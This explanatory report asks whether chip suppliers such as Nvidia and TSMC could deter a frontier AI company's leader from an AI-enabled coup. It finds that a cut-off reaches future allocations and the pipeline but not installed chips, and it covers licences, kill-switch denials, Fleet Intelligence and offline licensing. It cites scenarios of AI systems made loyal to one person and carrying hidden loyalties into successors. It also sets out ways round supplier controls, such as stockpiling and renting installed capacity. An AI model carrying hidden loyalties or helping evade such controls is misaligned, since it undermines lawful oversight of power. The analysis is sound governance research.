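# Why chip suppliers' leverage reaches future capacity but not installed hardware

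## What is the claim, and what must one know about AI chips to judge it?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run their models on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are others. No AI company makes its chips from start to finish, so each relies on a long chain of other firms, some of which have no close substitute.

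Some people find this dependence reassuring. They think the head of a leading AI company would gain nothing by attempting a seizure of control, that is, by using advanced AI to take power over the company, a state or more, outside lawful checks. Nvidia and the other suppliers would stop selling to the company, they argue, and the new ruler would soon lack the means to rule.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that the people most likely to stage such a takeover, even in an established democracy, are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person, then have those systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors. Or the executive could keep the best hacking, weapons-design and planning abilities from everyone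 else. These scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems available when the report came out.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the deterrence argument runs like this:

1. A frontier AI company depends on chip suppliers, the firms that design or sell accelerators or make parts for them.
2. If the company's leader seized control, the suppliers would refuse it new chips, support and upgrades. Call this a cut-off.
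3. Rivals would go on buying, so the company would lose its lead, and with the lead the power that it had brought.
4. A rational leader would foresee this and not try.

This version is a reconstruction, because no writer seems to state all four steps together. Those who come near do so in passing. The closest informal statement is a reader's comment on a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The commenter was responding to the idea that well-meaning people might stage a coup to prevent a worse one, and thought that seizing power without disruptions to supply chains and electricity "seems hard". The commenter added that if the plotters could still run their AI on less electricity, so could their adversaries, and the coup would bring no lasting power.

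The premise that AI companies depend on chip suppliers appears in *OpenAI Shows Us the Money*, an essay on OpenAI's data-centre deals. The essay describes a long-standing worry that OpenAI may keep quiet about the risks of AI because angering Nvidia could endanger its allocation, the share of a supplier's coming production promised to one buyer. This is a suspicion about OpenAI's motives, and keeping quiet is a much smaller concession than giving up a bid for power, but in both cases the supplier's leverage comes from its control over the buyer's allocation.

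Among researchers, the closest claim is in a footnote in Forethought's report. The report recommends "vertical disintegration", meaning that different firms should handle different stages of the AI business, and the footnote suggests "discouraging AI companies from designing AI chips in-house". The aim is to spread decisions among more people. Anyone who accepts that advice already thinks an independent chip supplier is some kind of check, but that is much weaker than the claim that a supplier's refusal would deter a determined leader.

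The reply to the deterrence argument starts from the premise that the company depends on its suppliers, and it can work even if they would refuse to supply the company. A refusal stops only chips that have not yet been delivered, while the leader acts with chips that are already running. If those chips are enough to finish the job, the shortage comes too late to stop the leader.

No single source sets out this whole reply either, but its parts are familiar. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a "software-only intelligence explosion", a rapid advance in AI driven mainly by AI systems doing machine-learning research, with little automation of chip design or production. In that case, a company would get more capability from the hardware it already had. Forethought expects that AI from a single project could eventually contribute more thinking to military research in months than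 the rest of the world does in a decade.

Not all of Forethought's scenarios support the reply, however. In one, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive then has the robots make an army of tiny drones. That leader needs outside suppliers for quite a long time. But the scenario is still a problem for the deterrence argument, because suppliers deliver while the company looks like an ordinary, very successful customer and nobody yet has a reason to refuse it.

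### What the chips do, and why companies keep buying

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and most of the work of making or using a model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers together. An accelerator does many of these multiplications at once.

Training sets a model's parameters. The company feeds data through the model, measures how wrong each prediction is, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. One chip would take far too long to do this, so thousands of chips split the work and constantly exchange results. Running a finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged. The chips take in a request and compute the answer piece by piece. One copy of a model occupies only a small part of a large fleet of chips, so the fleet can run many copies at once. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could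 afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

Largely the same chips can serve customers and run research, so a company can move capacity from its customers to its own researchers, or to whatever else its leader wants done. This is important to the reply because a leader could use more chips than the company ordinarily devotes to research.

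Training and inference both drive companies to buy more chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on the most secretive companies after early 2025. Serving customers also takes a lot of computation, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that stops buying soon pays more than its rivals for the same work.

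Supply has not kept up with demand. Fortune (2026) reported that the shortage of GPUs affects even Nvidia's own research teams. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A company that rents from a competitor at that price is clearly short of chips, and the deterrence argument is right to start from that shortage.

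### From the designer to the AI company

The supply chain begins with a designer. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale, while Google and Amazon design them largely for their own data centres. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For advanced accelerators, this is mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC. A few Korean and US firms make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part, and TSMC is central to this step too. Server makers build these parts into machines. Cloud hosts, the firms that own or operate data centres, install the machines and rent out computing time to AI companies.

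The foundry depends on its own suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) singles out the Dutch firm ASML, whose extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns on chips, and cites OECD work on how market shares can understate dependence on one input that is hard to replace. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses public records of who supplies whom to rank firms by their position in the chain. TSMC, the chip company Groq and several data-centre operators rank near the top, while government agencies and corporate buyers such as Uber rank lower. The exact ranks mean little because the search started from providers of large models, which skews the results.

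Companies differ in how much they depend on Nvidia. *AI #160*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, observes that Google and Amazon already need Nvidia less than others do, because the TPU is in some ways the better chip and Trainium is a credible alternative at least inside Amazon. It adds that Nvidia benefits from having many smaller customers, since a few giant ones could bargain harder. A second source of chips only partly undermines the first step of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that adding a second designer does little if both designers rely on the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier. Engineers may also have to rewrite their software for the new chip. So the suppliers with the widest reach may be TSMC and the memory makers, even though people usually describe the threat as Nvidia refusing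 to supply chips.

Chip suppliers normally give up ownership early. When Nvidia sells to a server maker or a cloud host, the buyer becomes the owner of the chips, and a server maker then sells the finished machines to the cloud host. The cloud host usually rents the machines to an AI company and remains their owner. The evidence for when ownership passes from the supplier is indirect. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and other sellers may book revenue before the cloud host takes delivery, for instance when they sell to a server maker. A firm ordinarily books revenue once the buyer has control of the goods, though individual contracts could differ on when ownership passes. Google and Amazon, by contrast, mostly keep the chips they design and rent out time on them, so each is both a chip supplier and a cloud host.

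### Installed chips, chips in the pipeline, and promised chips

Fleets mix several generations and makes of chip, so a plain count is not very informative. Analysts instead convert a fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same total peak computing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* takes each chip's peak speed from its specifications, in 8-bit operations per second. The H100, launched in 2022, peaks at roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second, so 1,000 chips that each peak at 5,000 trillion count as 2,500 H100e.

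The H100e measures what a chip could do at best, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ in memory, networking and how busy their owners keep them. It is still good enough for comparing the sizes of fleets. With some assumptions about OpenAI's mix of GPUs, Epoch AI converts the company's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, or a little over a kilowatt each.

The word "chips" in the deterrence argument covers three different stocks, and a cut-off does something different to each.

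The installed fleet is what a company can use today, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute share, its fraction of the world's fleet, was then between 10% and 15%. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100e and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 4 million H100e in operation, and DeepMind probably used slightly under half of them. Epoch calls its figures for individual companies tentative.

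The pipeline consists of chips that suppliers have sold or delivered but nobody has yet switched on. By the end of 2025 suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which 16 million were in operation and about 4 million were in the pipeline. The 16 million figure is based on an assumed lag of one quarter between sale and use. If the lag is two quarters, only 12 million were running and 8 million, or two fifths of all sales, were in the pipeline. The cloud host CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Any time that chips spend waiting at a server maker adds to the lag.

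Future allocations are promises to supply chips that mostly do not exist yet. The amounts are very large. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and in April 2026 Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google that will come into service over several years.

A cut-off ends a customer's future allocations. These are also the chips that outsiders can track most easily. *The Closing Window* (2026), which asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges it considerably easier to track the production of new chips than to track chips already sold and distributed. A cut-off may stop some chips in the pipeline and miss others, depending on whether the supplier still owns them. Installed chips keep running unless the supplier has some way to reach chips it no longer owns.

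How much computing power a supply cutoff leaves a leading AI company with depends on how fast the company had been growing. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If suppliers had cut it off at the start of 2025, OpenAI could still have used nearly all of those 400,000 throughout the year. But leaving aside whatever was already in the pipeline, it would have ended the year with less than a quarter of the computing power it actually reached.

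## What can suppliers withhold, and how soon is it felt?

An AI company with plenty of money still needs a place in the supplier's queue. Nvidia decides who gets how many of its chips and when. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki of a 2026 interview with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia starts from each customer's forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether the customer's data centre is ready, and then serves customers in the order in which they ordered. A customer with an unfinished building may slip down the queue. Huang denied that Nvidia sells to the highest bidder and said its quoted prices do not rise with demand.

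Nvidia has a commercial reason to look fair in allocating chips, because buyers who suspect favouritism might order more than they need or turn to its competitor AMD, as Fortune (2024) explained. So Nvidia tells the large cloud hosts, which then made up 40% of its data-centre business, which products are coming, when, and how many they will get.

Nvidia still has a lot of discretion over who gets its chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes Huang as always having closely watched how the company divides chips among its cloud customers. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a machine-written French summary of that article, adds that he has to keep these customers from switching to AMD or Google's TPU. News reports conflict on whether Huang still runs Nvidia because the company announced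 his resignation on 12 November 2026 and his reinstatement on 23 November. He testified to a US Senate committee as chief executive on 3 December.

### How scarce the chips are

Nvidia puts customers' orders ahead of projects that its own managers consider important. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep-learning research at Nvidia, says his team's main complaint is that it wants more GPUs, and that finding them is now one of his main jobs. When he asks Huang, the answer may be "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." The shortage also means that if Nvidia refused to supply a customer, others would soon buy the chips, because many are waiting for them.

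Nvidia names selected cloud hosts Nvidia Cloud Partners, which gives them its public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia also keeps a list of pre-approved buyers in Asia.

More recently, Nvidia has reportedly begun requiring neoclouds, cloud hosts whose business is renting out AI chips, to list their customers and each customer's needs before they receive an allocation. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays these claims from a report by The Information. The details are uncertain because this is a second-hand account in a small outlet and Nvidia declined to comment.

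Nvidia can therefore deny a customer not only chips but also priority, partner status, early knowledge of coming products and financial help. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip industry analysis firm, describes one form of such help, in which Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum income from its GPUs and takes a share of any revenue above that level.

### The conditions of November 2026

The best recent example of this power involves Chinese AI developers. The US has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Many did, and Chinese technology groups became the biggest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia.

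On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) attributes the details to five unnamed people. The rule applied to new contracts but not existing ones, and Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed it on only by word of mouth. Nvidia had not imposed such a restriction before, and when AFP asked about it, the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

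The rule applied worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia had also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by at least half. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Nvidia had begun requiring Southeast Asian providers to join Fleet Intelligence, a service that tracks which chips a data centre has and where they are, before they could become Cloud Partners. Nvidia has not said whether existing partners must join to keep their status.

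On 16 November the US Commerce Department also announced a rule, in force from 19 November, that requires data centres abroad to have a US licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

A week later the private conditions became stricter. Firms that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC story based on two unnamed people and cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, draws on the same CNBC reporting but attributes a milder position to Nvidia itself, which had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. If that is right,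 Nvidia had by then acknowledged something close to the 51% rule, although CNBC describes a share of GPUs and the Financial Times a share of services.

On 30 November, Nvidia itself announced that it would require some overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence and would inspect customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence then covered a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a very small part of a world fleet of many millions. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for customers who fail to comply.

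### How a threat to future chips changes the use of installed ones

Nvidia did not own the chips that Chinese companies were renting, but it could influence who used them because the cloud hosts wanted to buy more. Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 GPUs, rents 7,000 of them to Chinese firms and wants to buy 5,000 more. If existing leases count towards the 51% rule, it may rent at most 7,350 of its 15,000 GPUs to Chinese firms after the purchase. It can keep its current tenants, but nearly all of the new chips must go to other customers. The sellers' stricter condition, if they apply it to the whole fleet, would require the neocloud to stop renting all 7,000 GPUs to Chinese firms before it received any new chips. A neocloud that did not want more chips could ignore both requirements.

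Cloud hosts and sellers appear to have changed their behaviour. Sellers began looking for other buyers, and thousands of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, were offered for resale. Asian data centres began seeking American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. But nobody can tell how much of this Nvidia caused, because these reports came after the US rule, which has the force of law.

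Chip prices in China are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 internationally sold for $2.8 million in China in October. The Financial Times partly attributes the scarcity and high price of computing power for Chinese AI companies to Nvidia's own crackdowns. However, the US had already banned the sale of B300s to China, and a ban alone would raise prices sharply. The October price also predates the first reports of the 51% rule, although Nvidia may have told its partners about the rule earlier. The safest conclusion is that refusing to sell chips makes them much more expensive, but some still get through.

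The same method could work against a frontier AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so Nvidia would have to refuse chips to any cloud host that kept serving them. But November's measures are a weak precedent, because they fell largely on smaller foreign firms and the US government was pushing in the same direction. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have far more bargaining power than a neocloud in Malaysia, and Amazon and Google have their own chips.

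Nvidia's general attitude to American customers also makes a quick refusal to supply them less likely. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that America should always get the most advanced chips first. He also said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. That suggests Nvidia would follow an order to cut off an American company. It is much weaker evidence about whether Nvidia would do so on its own judgement, perhaps while the facts were still in dispute.

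### How long the pipeline hides a refusal

A supplier's refusal to sell takes time to limit the number of chips a company can use. Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use one to two quarters after they are sold. On that assumption, if every supplier had stopped selling at the end of 2025, the world's fleet would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds as chips already sold came into service.

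The same reasoning applies to one company. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, or about 41% a quarter if the growth is smooth. Suppose a company growing this fast has the same lag as the world as a whole. After a refusal, its fleet would keep growing as planned for three to six months, because the chips for those months have already left the supplier, and then stop growing. If *L* is the lag and *t* is the time since the refusal, both in years, the fleet would be $4^{-(t-L)}$ times its planned size for any *t* greater than *L*.

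| Time since the refusal | Share of planned fleet, with no pipeline | With a one-quarter lag | With a two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 9 months | 35% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 25% | 35% | 50% |

With a two-quarter lag, the company would notice no shortage for half a year. A company with slower growth plans would lose less at every point in the table.

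These figures assume that the supplier lets orders already in the pipeline ship, and it may not. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* relays a late-November Financial Times report that Nvidia was not allowing server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to ship orders to customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the report is right, Nvidia can hold up machines that are still with a server maker, even after booking the sale.

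The delay a buyer can rely on is therefore the time between delivery and use, which at CoreWeave had fallen to weeks by late 2025. A determined supplier might affect the buyer within weeks if server makers cooperated, while one that stopped only its own new sales would need three to six months.

A leader who expected a refusal might try to stockpile chips. Nvidia's allocation method makes this harder, since customers without a finished data centre may have to wait. But a company could still order early for its finished buildings, and large orders would not look suspicious during a fast expansion.

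Lenders can react before a chip cutoff affects a buyer's computing capacity. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware), citing unnamed sources, reports that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a contract to provide computing power to ByteDance, was losing its financing because banks had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit while deliveries were in doubt. The report appeared within weeks of the new US rule. A frontier company that lost its allocation could have the same problem, which would threaten its planned buildings and power supplies as well as its future chips. The banks' reaction would not affect the chips it already runs.

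### What a refusal would cost the supplier

Signed contracts are one obstacle to withholding chips, because a supplier that refuses to fill an order it has accepted may owe damages unless the contract or a government order excuses it. Nvidia seems to have respected its contracts when it acted alone, since the 51% rule left existing deals untouched. The halt in Southeast Asia did interrupt existing orders, but by then the new US rule gave Nvidia a reason to stop. A leader who had seized control might therefore have less to fear from Nvidia in the first weeks, before any government had acted, than later.

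Nvidia would also lose money, though how much depends on the market. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the US rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal. IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* reports that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, so the loss would be about 10% to 13% of a year's revenue at that rate. During a shortage, refusing one large customer should cost Nvidia less, because other customers would take the chips. In a glut, Nvidia might not find other buyers, and The Information reports growing questions about a possible glut in 2027.

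The threat is also weaker when something other than chips limits the buyer, because a company that cannot finance or house more GPUs loses little if Nvidia refuses to sell them. SemiAnalysis found that the main limit on new capacity was data centres in 2025 and chip production by early 2026, and that financing had become one of the biggest obstacles by mid-2026.

Nvidia's revenue guarantees could also make it costly to press a neocloud to drop a large tenant, because Nvidia might have to pay the guaranteed minimum itself if no replacement came along. According to Faisal, Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion, although these depend on the operator securing financing, installing the equipment and getting Nvidia's approval.

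Refusing to supply one company would also alarm Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia promised even-handed allocation in 2024 partly to keep buyers from turning to AMD, and a large customer that saw a competitor lose its supply would have good reason to seek a second source. Nvidia might limit the damage if everyone agreed that the refused company had committed a crime, but if the company denied it, other buyers might conclude that their own allocation depended on Nvidia's opinion of them.

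### Ways round a refusal by Nvidia

Companies differ greatly in how much Nvidia's refusal to sell would hurt them. Google DeepMind can use its parent company's TPUs. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, perhaps half of its fleet, according to Epoch AI, and it also rents TPUs from Google. A refusal would slow Anthropic down but leave much of its growth intact. OpenAI would have more to replace because its fleet then consisted largely of Nvidia GPUs, although it signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026.

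A company that looks for replacements only after Nvidia refuses to supply it would have to wait behind other customers. Goldman reports that Amazon has already sold most of the output of some Trainium chips years ahead. Switching is also difficult because programmers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon, Google and OpenAI are developing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, but that after years of work and tens of billions of dollars, their platforms still rely heavily on its software and manufacturing pipeline.

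Renting installed chips would be quicker. Anthropic's deal for xAI's Colossus 1 gave it about 300,000 H100e that were already installed, so no supplier had to make new chips. Nvidia could answer such a deal only by threatening the owner's next delivery, as it did with the neoclouds. A company could also buy second-hand chips through intermediaries, but the amounts look small for a frontier company. US prosecutors have accused people connected with Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China, a sixth of what Anthropic may pay in a year for the Colossus machines.

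Chinese companies have also tried weaker chips. Tom's Hardware reports that they bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026 and have ordered over six million of a newer card that US rules allow, although Nvidia could reportedly make only about three million of those in 2027. The B300 has about 3.4 times as much memory as the newer card and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. The weaker cards also come from Nvidia, so they wouldn't help a company that Nvidia had refused to supply. Chinese-made accelerators would help, but total supply in China, at up to 3.5 million chips this year, is already well short of demand.

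TSMC and the memory makers could close more of these routes than Nvidia, because the rival designers depend on them too. TSMC already affects which buyers get chips. Much of Nvidia's capacity there may shift in 2027 to Rubin, its next generation of chips. This is one reason Chinese buyers of the permitted card may receive as little as 5% to 10% of what they requested.

TSMC normally sells to chip designers, not directly to most AI companies. To cut off one AI company, it would have to persuade Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to withhold finished chips, or reduce a designer's supply, which would also hurt that designer's other customers. TSMC could directly refuse an order from a company that designs its own accelerators, as OpenAI is trying to do. A refusal by TSMC would also take longer to have an effect than one by Nvidia, because chips already fabricated would still be packaged, assembled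 into servers and delivered to data centres.

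## Can a supplier switch off or recall chips it has delivered?

Suppliers apparently cannot switch off or recall the chips that AI companies run today. Nvidia says that neither it nor anyone else can disable its GPUs remotely, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. Nvidia could end a customer's software licences, which would make the customer's use of that software unlawful, but the chips would keep working. Researchers have designed off-switch mechanisms, and a US congressman plans to propose something similar in 2027.

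### What the buyer gets and what Nvidia keeps

Nvidia can't take back an accelerator that a buyer owns just because it objects to what the buyer does with it. The nearest thing to a recall is a reported condition that lets Nvidia reclaim GPUs from a neocloud whose data centre is running late. That condition applies to chips that haven't been installed, and Nvidia would still need the neocloud's cooperation or a court order. A leader seizing control would not cooperate and might ignore the courts.

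Nvidia keeps more control over the software that the chip needs. The lowest layer of this software is firmware, the code on the chip's circuit board that starts the chip and manages its basic functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's documentation on how the H100 protects this code. Each time the chip starts, a security component checks that the firmware carries a digital signature that only someone with Nvidia's secret key could have produced. The component can also block old versions of the firmware.

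Only Nvidia can write new firmware for an H100, but that doesn't let it install the firmware remotely. The version already on the chip has a valid signature, so the chip will keep starting with it. To use its signature against an owner, Nvidia would have to write firmware with a new restriction and get the owner to install it.

The driver, the program through which a server sends work to its GPUs, runs on top of the firmware. Programming tools such as CUDA, and paid packages for running AI in large organisations, run on top of the driver. Customers license this software but don't own it. The hardware normally comes with a warranty, under which the seller repairs or replaces faulty parts. If the supplier cancelled the warranty, the owner would have to deal with breakdowns, but working chips would keep working.

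### What ending a software licence would change

Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence ends without notice if the user breaks any of its terms or takes part in a lawsuit against Nvidia over the software. The user must then stop using the driver and destroy every copy. Because the licence allows only lawful uses, a company whose leader turned its GPUs against the government would probably lose its licence immediately, without any decision by Nvidia.

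If the supplier ended the driver licence, the driver would still run because it is a program on the company's own servers. The end of the licence changes only what the company may lawfully do with the driver.

It is less clear whether Nvidia could withdraw the licence from a customer that had broken no terms. Nvidia describes the licence as "revocable", but the termination clause covers only breaches and lawsuits. A customer who thought Nvidia had ended the licence wrongly would gain little by claiming damages, because the licence limits Nvidia's total liability to five dollars.

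A separate agreement, which Nvidia last revised in May 2026, covers its paid packages and many of its free tools. Under it Nvidia can act on several grounds, most of which take longer than the driver licence:

- If the customer's use materially breaches the agreement or breaks the law, Nvidia can end it with written notice. A customer who can put the breach right has 30 days to do so, or five if the breach is an unpaid bill.
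- If Nvidia reasonably judges that it must end the agreement to comply with the law, it can do so with written notice. The agreement sets no minimum period in this case, so a government order could make things move quickly.
- Either side can end licences for free tools on 30 days' notice, without giving a reason.

Customers who pay by subscription lose their rights when the subscription runs out. After their support contract ends, customers with perpetual licences may keep using the last version Nvidia supported, but they too lose their rights if Nvidia terminates the agreement.

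After the software licence is terminated, the customer must destroy its copies and certify this in writing if Nvidia asks. Nvidia can audit customers for three years afterwards. It can also ask a court in any country to order the customer to stop using the software, and the agreement's cap on damages doesn't protect a customer that has used the software outside its licence. These terms would worry a company that expected to answer to a court, and a cloud host with thousands of other customers would probably obey them, but a leader who expected to control the state within months would have much less reason to care.

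Some paid packages might stop without a court order. Nvidia's agreement refers to licence keys, and software that checks a key could stop when the key expires. But Nvidia promises that, to its knowledge, its paid software contains no "time bombs" or "disabling code" that would make it unusable. The promise applies when the customer receives or downloads the software, and it doesn't cover free software or the chips. If a few packages did stop, a frontier company's engineers could replace them, but the company can't do without the driver.

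### Nvidia's denial that its chips have a kill switch

A kill switch in a chip is a built-in control that lets someone disable the chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way into it. In August 2025 Nvidia denied that its chips had either, in a statement that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. American lawmakers were then proposing that chip makers build location checks into their products to stop smuggling to China, and some commentators also wanted smuggled chips to be disabled.

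Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the company's GPUs have no kill switch and should not have one. The GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could be dangerous. Hackers would look for the switch and might find it. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single fault can bring down a system, and a kill switch would be such a fault. The statement rejects the comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe remotely, because the phone's user chooses and controls that feature. Nvidia instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

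The Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, is a historical example of a chip with a government back door. It encrypted messages, but the government could obtain the keys to read them. Security researchers then found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system, and the back door made users distrust it.

American proposals for tracking chips led China's top cybersecurity regulator to call Nvidia in and ask whether its products had back doors the US could use, according to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The chip at issue was the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed for sale in China under US export rules.

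Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny having a kill switch, since Chinese customers would hardly buy chips that Washington could turn off. Outsiders can't easily check the denial, because much of the code is secret and the driver licence forbids reverse-engineering. But the same commercial interest gave Nvidia a good reason not to build a kill switch, and getting caught in a lie would badly damage the company. The long struggle over smuggling also suggests that no kill switch exists, because US lawmakers would have less reason to argue about how to find smuggled Nvidia chips in China if the US could already disable them.

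The denial covers chips as they are now, and Nvidia could design them differently. In 2021 it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. Petrie thinks this was probably harder than adding an off-switch, because the restriction had to distinguish mining from other work.

### What Fleet Intelligence can see

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now requires some foreign neoclouds to use, is Nvidia's closest approach to monitoring chips after delivery. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers, and the agent sends data about the GPUs to a service that Nvidia runs.

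Most of the data is about the machines' health. Nvidia said at the general release in May 2026 that the service records power use, temperature, how busy the GPUs and their memory are, errors, and faults in the connections between chips. The service also lists which GPUs an operator has and which driver and firmware versions they run.

The service also checks whether anyone has tampered with a GPU, through a process called attestation. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the results with a certificate built into the chip. Another Nvidia service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or fail. Attestation works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Fleet Intelligence can do only the other monitoring.

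Nvidia estimates a chip's location from the time that messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. It may be much closer, since indirect routes and busy networks add delay. Timing messages to servers in several places narrows the estimate. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet-based location services, which is usually enough to identify the country.

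Nvidia says it cannot use this service to disable a chip because data flows only one way. Its servers receive reports but can't write anything back to the chip, and the agent doesn't change the settings of the machine it runs on. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that others can confirm this. The firmware underneath is secret, so customers still have to rely on Nvidia's word for that part.

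During a seizure of control, Fleet Intelligence might show Nvidia where a company's GPUs were and that they were busy, but the data Nvidia lists would not reveal what the models were doing. The requirement to install the service has a different purpose, which is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", in Nvidia's words (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar, it will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when US export officials inspect a site. An American company whose GPUs are in the US does not have to install the service.

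### A licence to run, step by step

A licence to run would turn the question round. Nobody would have to send a chip an order to stop, because it would stop by itself unless someone kept giving it permission. Two groups of researchers, Aarne and colleagues and Kulp and colleagues, proposed the general idea under the name "offline licensing", and Petrie turned it into a detailed design. This kind of licence is a technical lock and has nothing to do with Nvidia's software licences, so the word "permit" is clearer for each individual permission. The design works as follows:

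1. A regulator decides that a company may use a certain chip and creates a permit, a small file with the chip's identity number, a number for the permit itself and an allowance of computation. The regulator signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret.
2. The owner loads the permit onto the chip. The regulator could send it by email or through a website, so the chip itself needs no internet connection.
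3. The chip checks that the permit names this chip, has a higher number than any permit it has already used, and gives a sensible allowance. It also checks the regulator's signature with the matching public key, which is part of its firmware.
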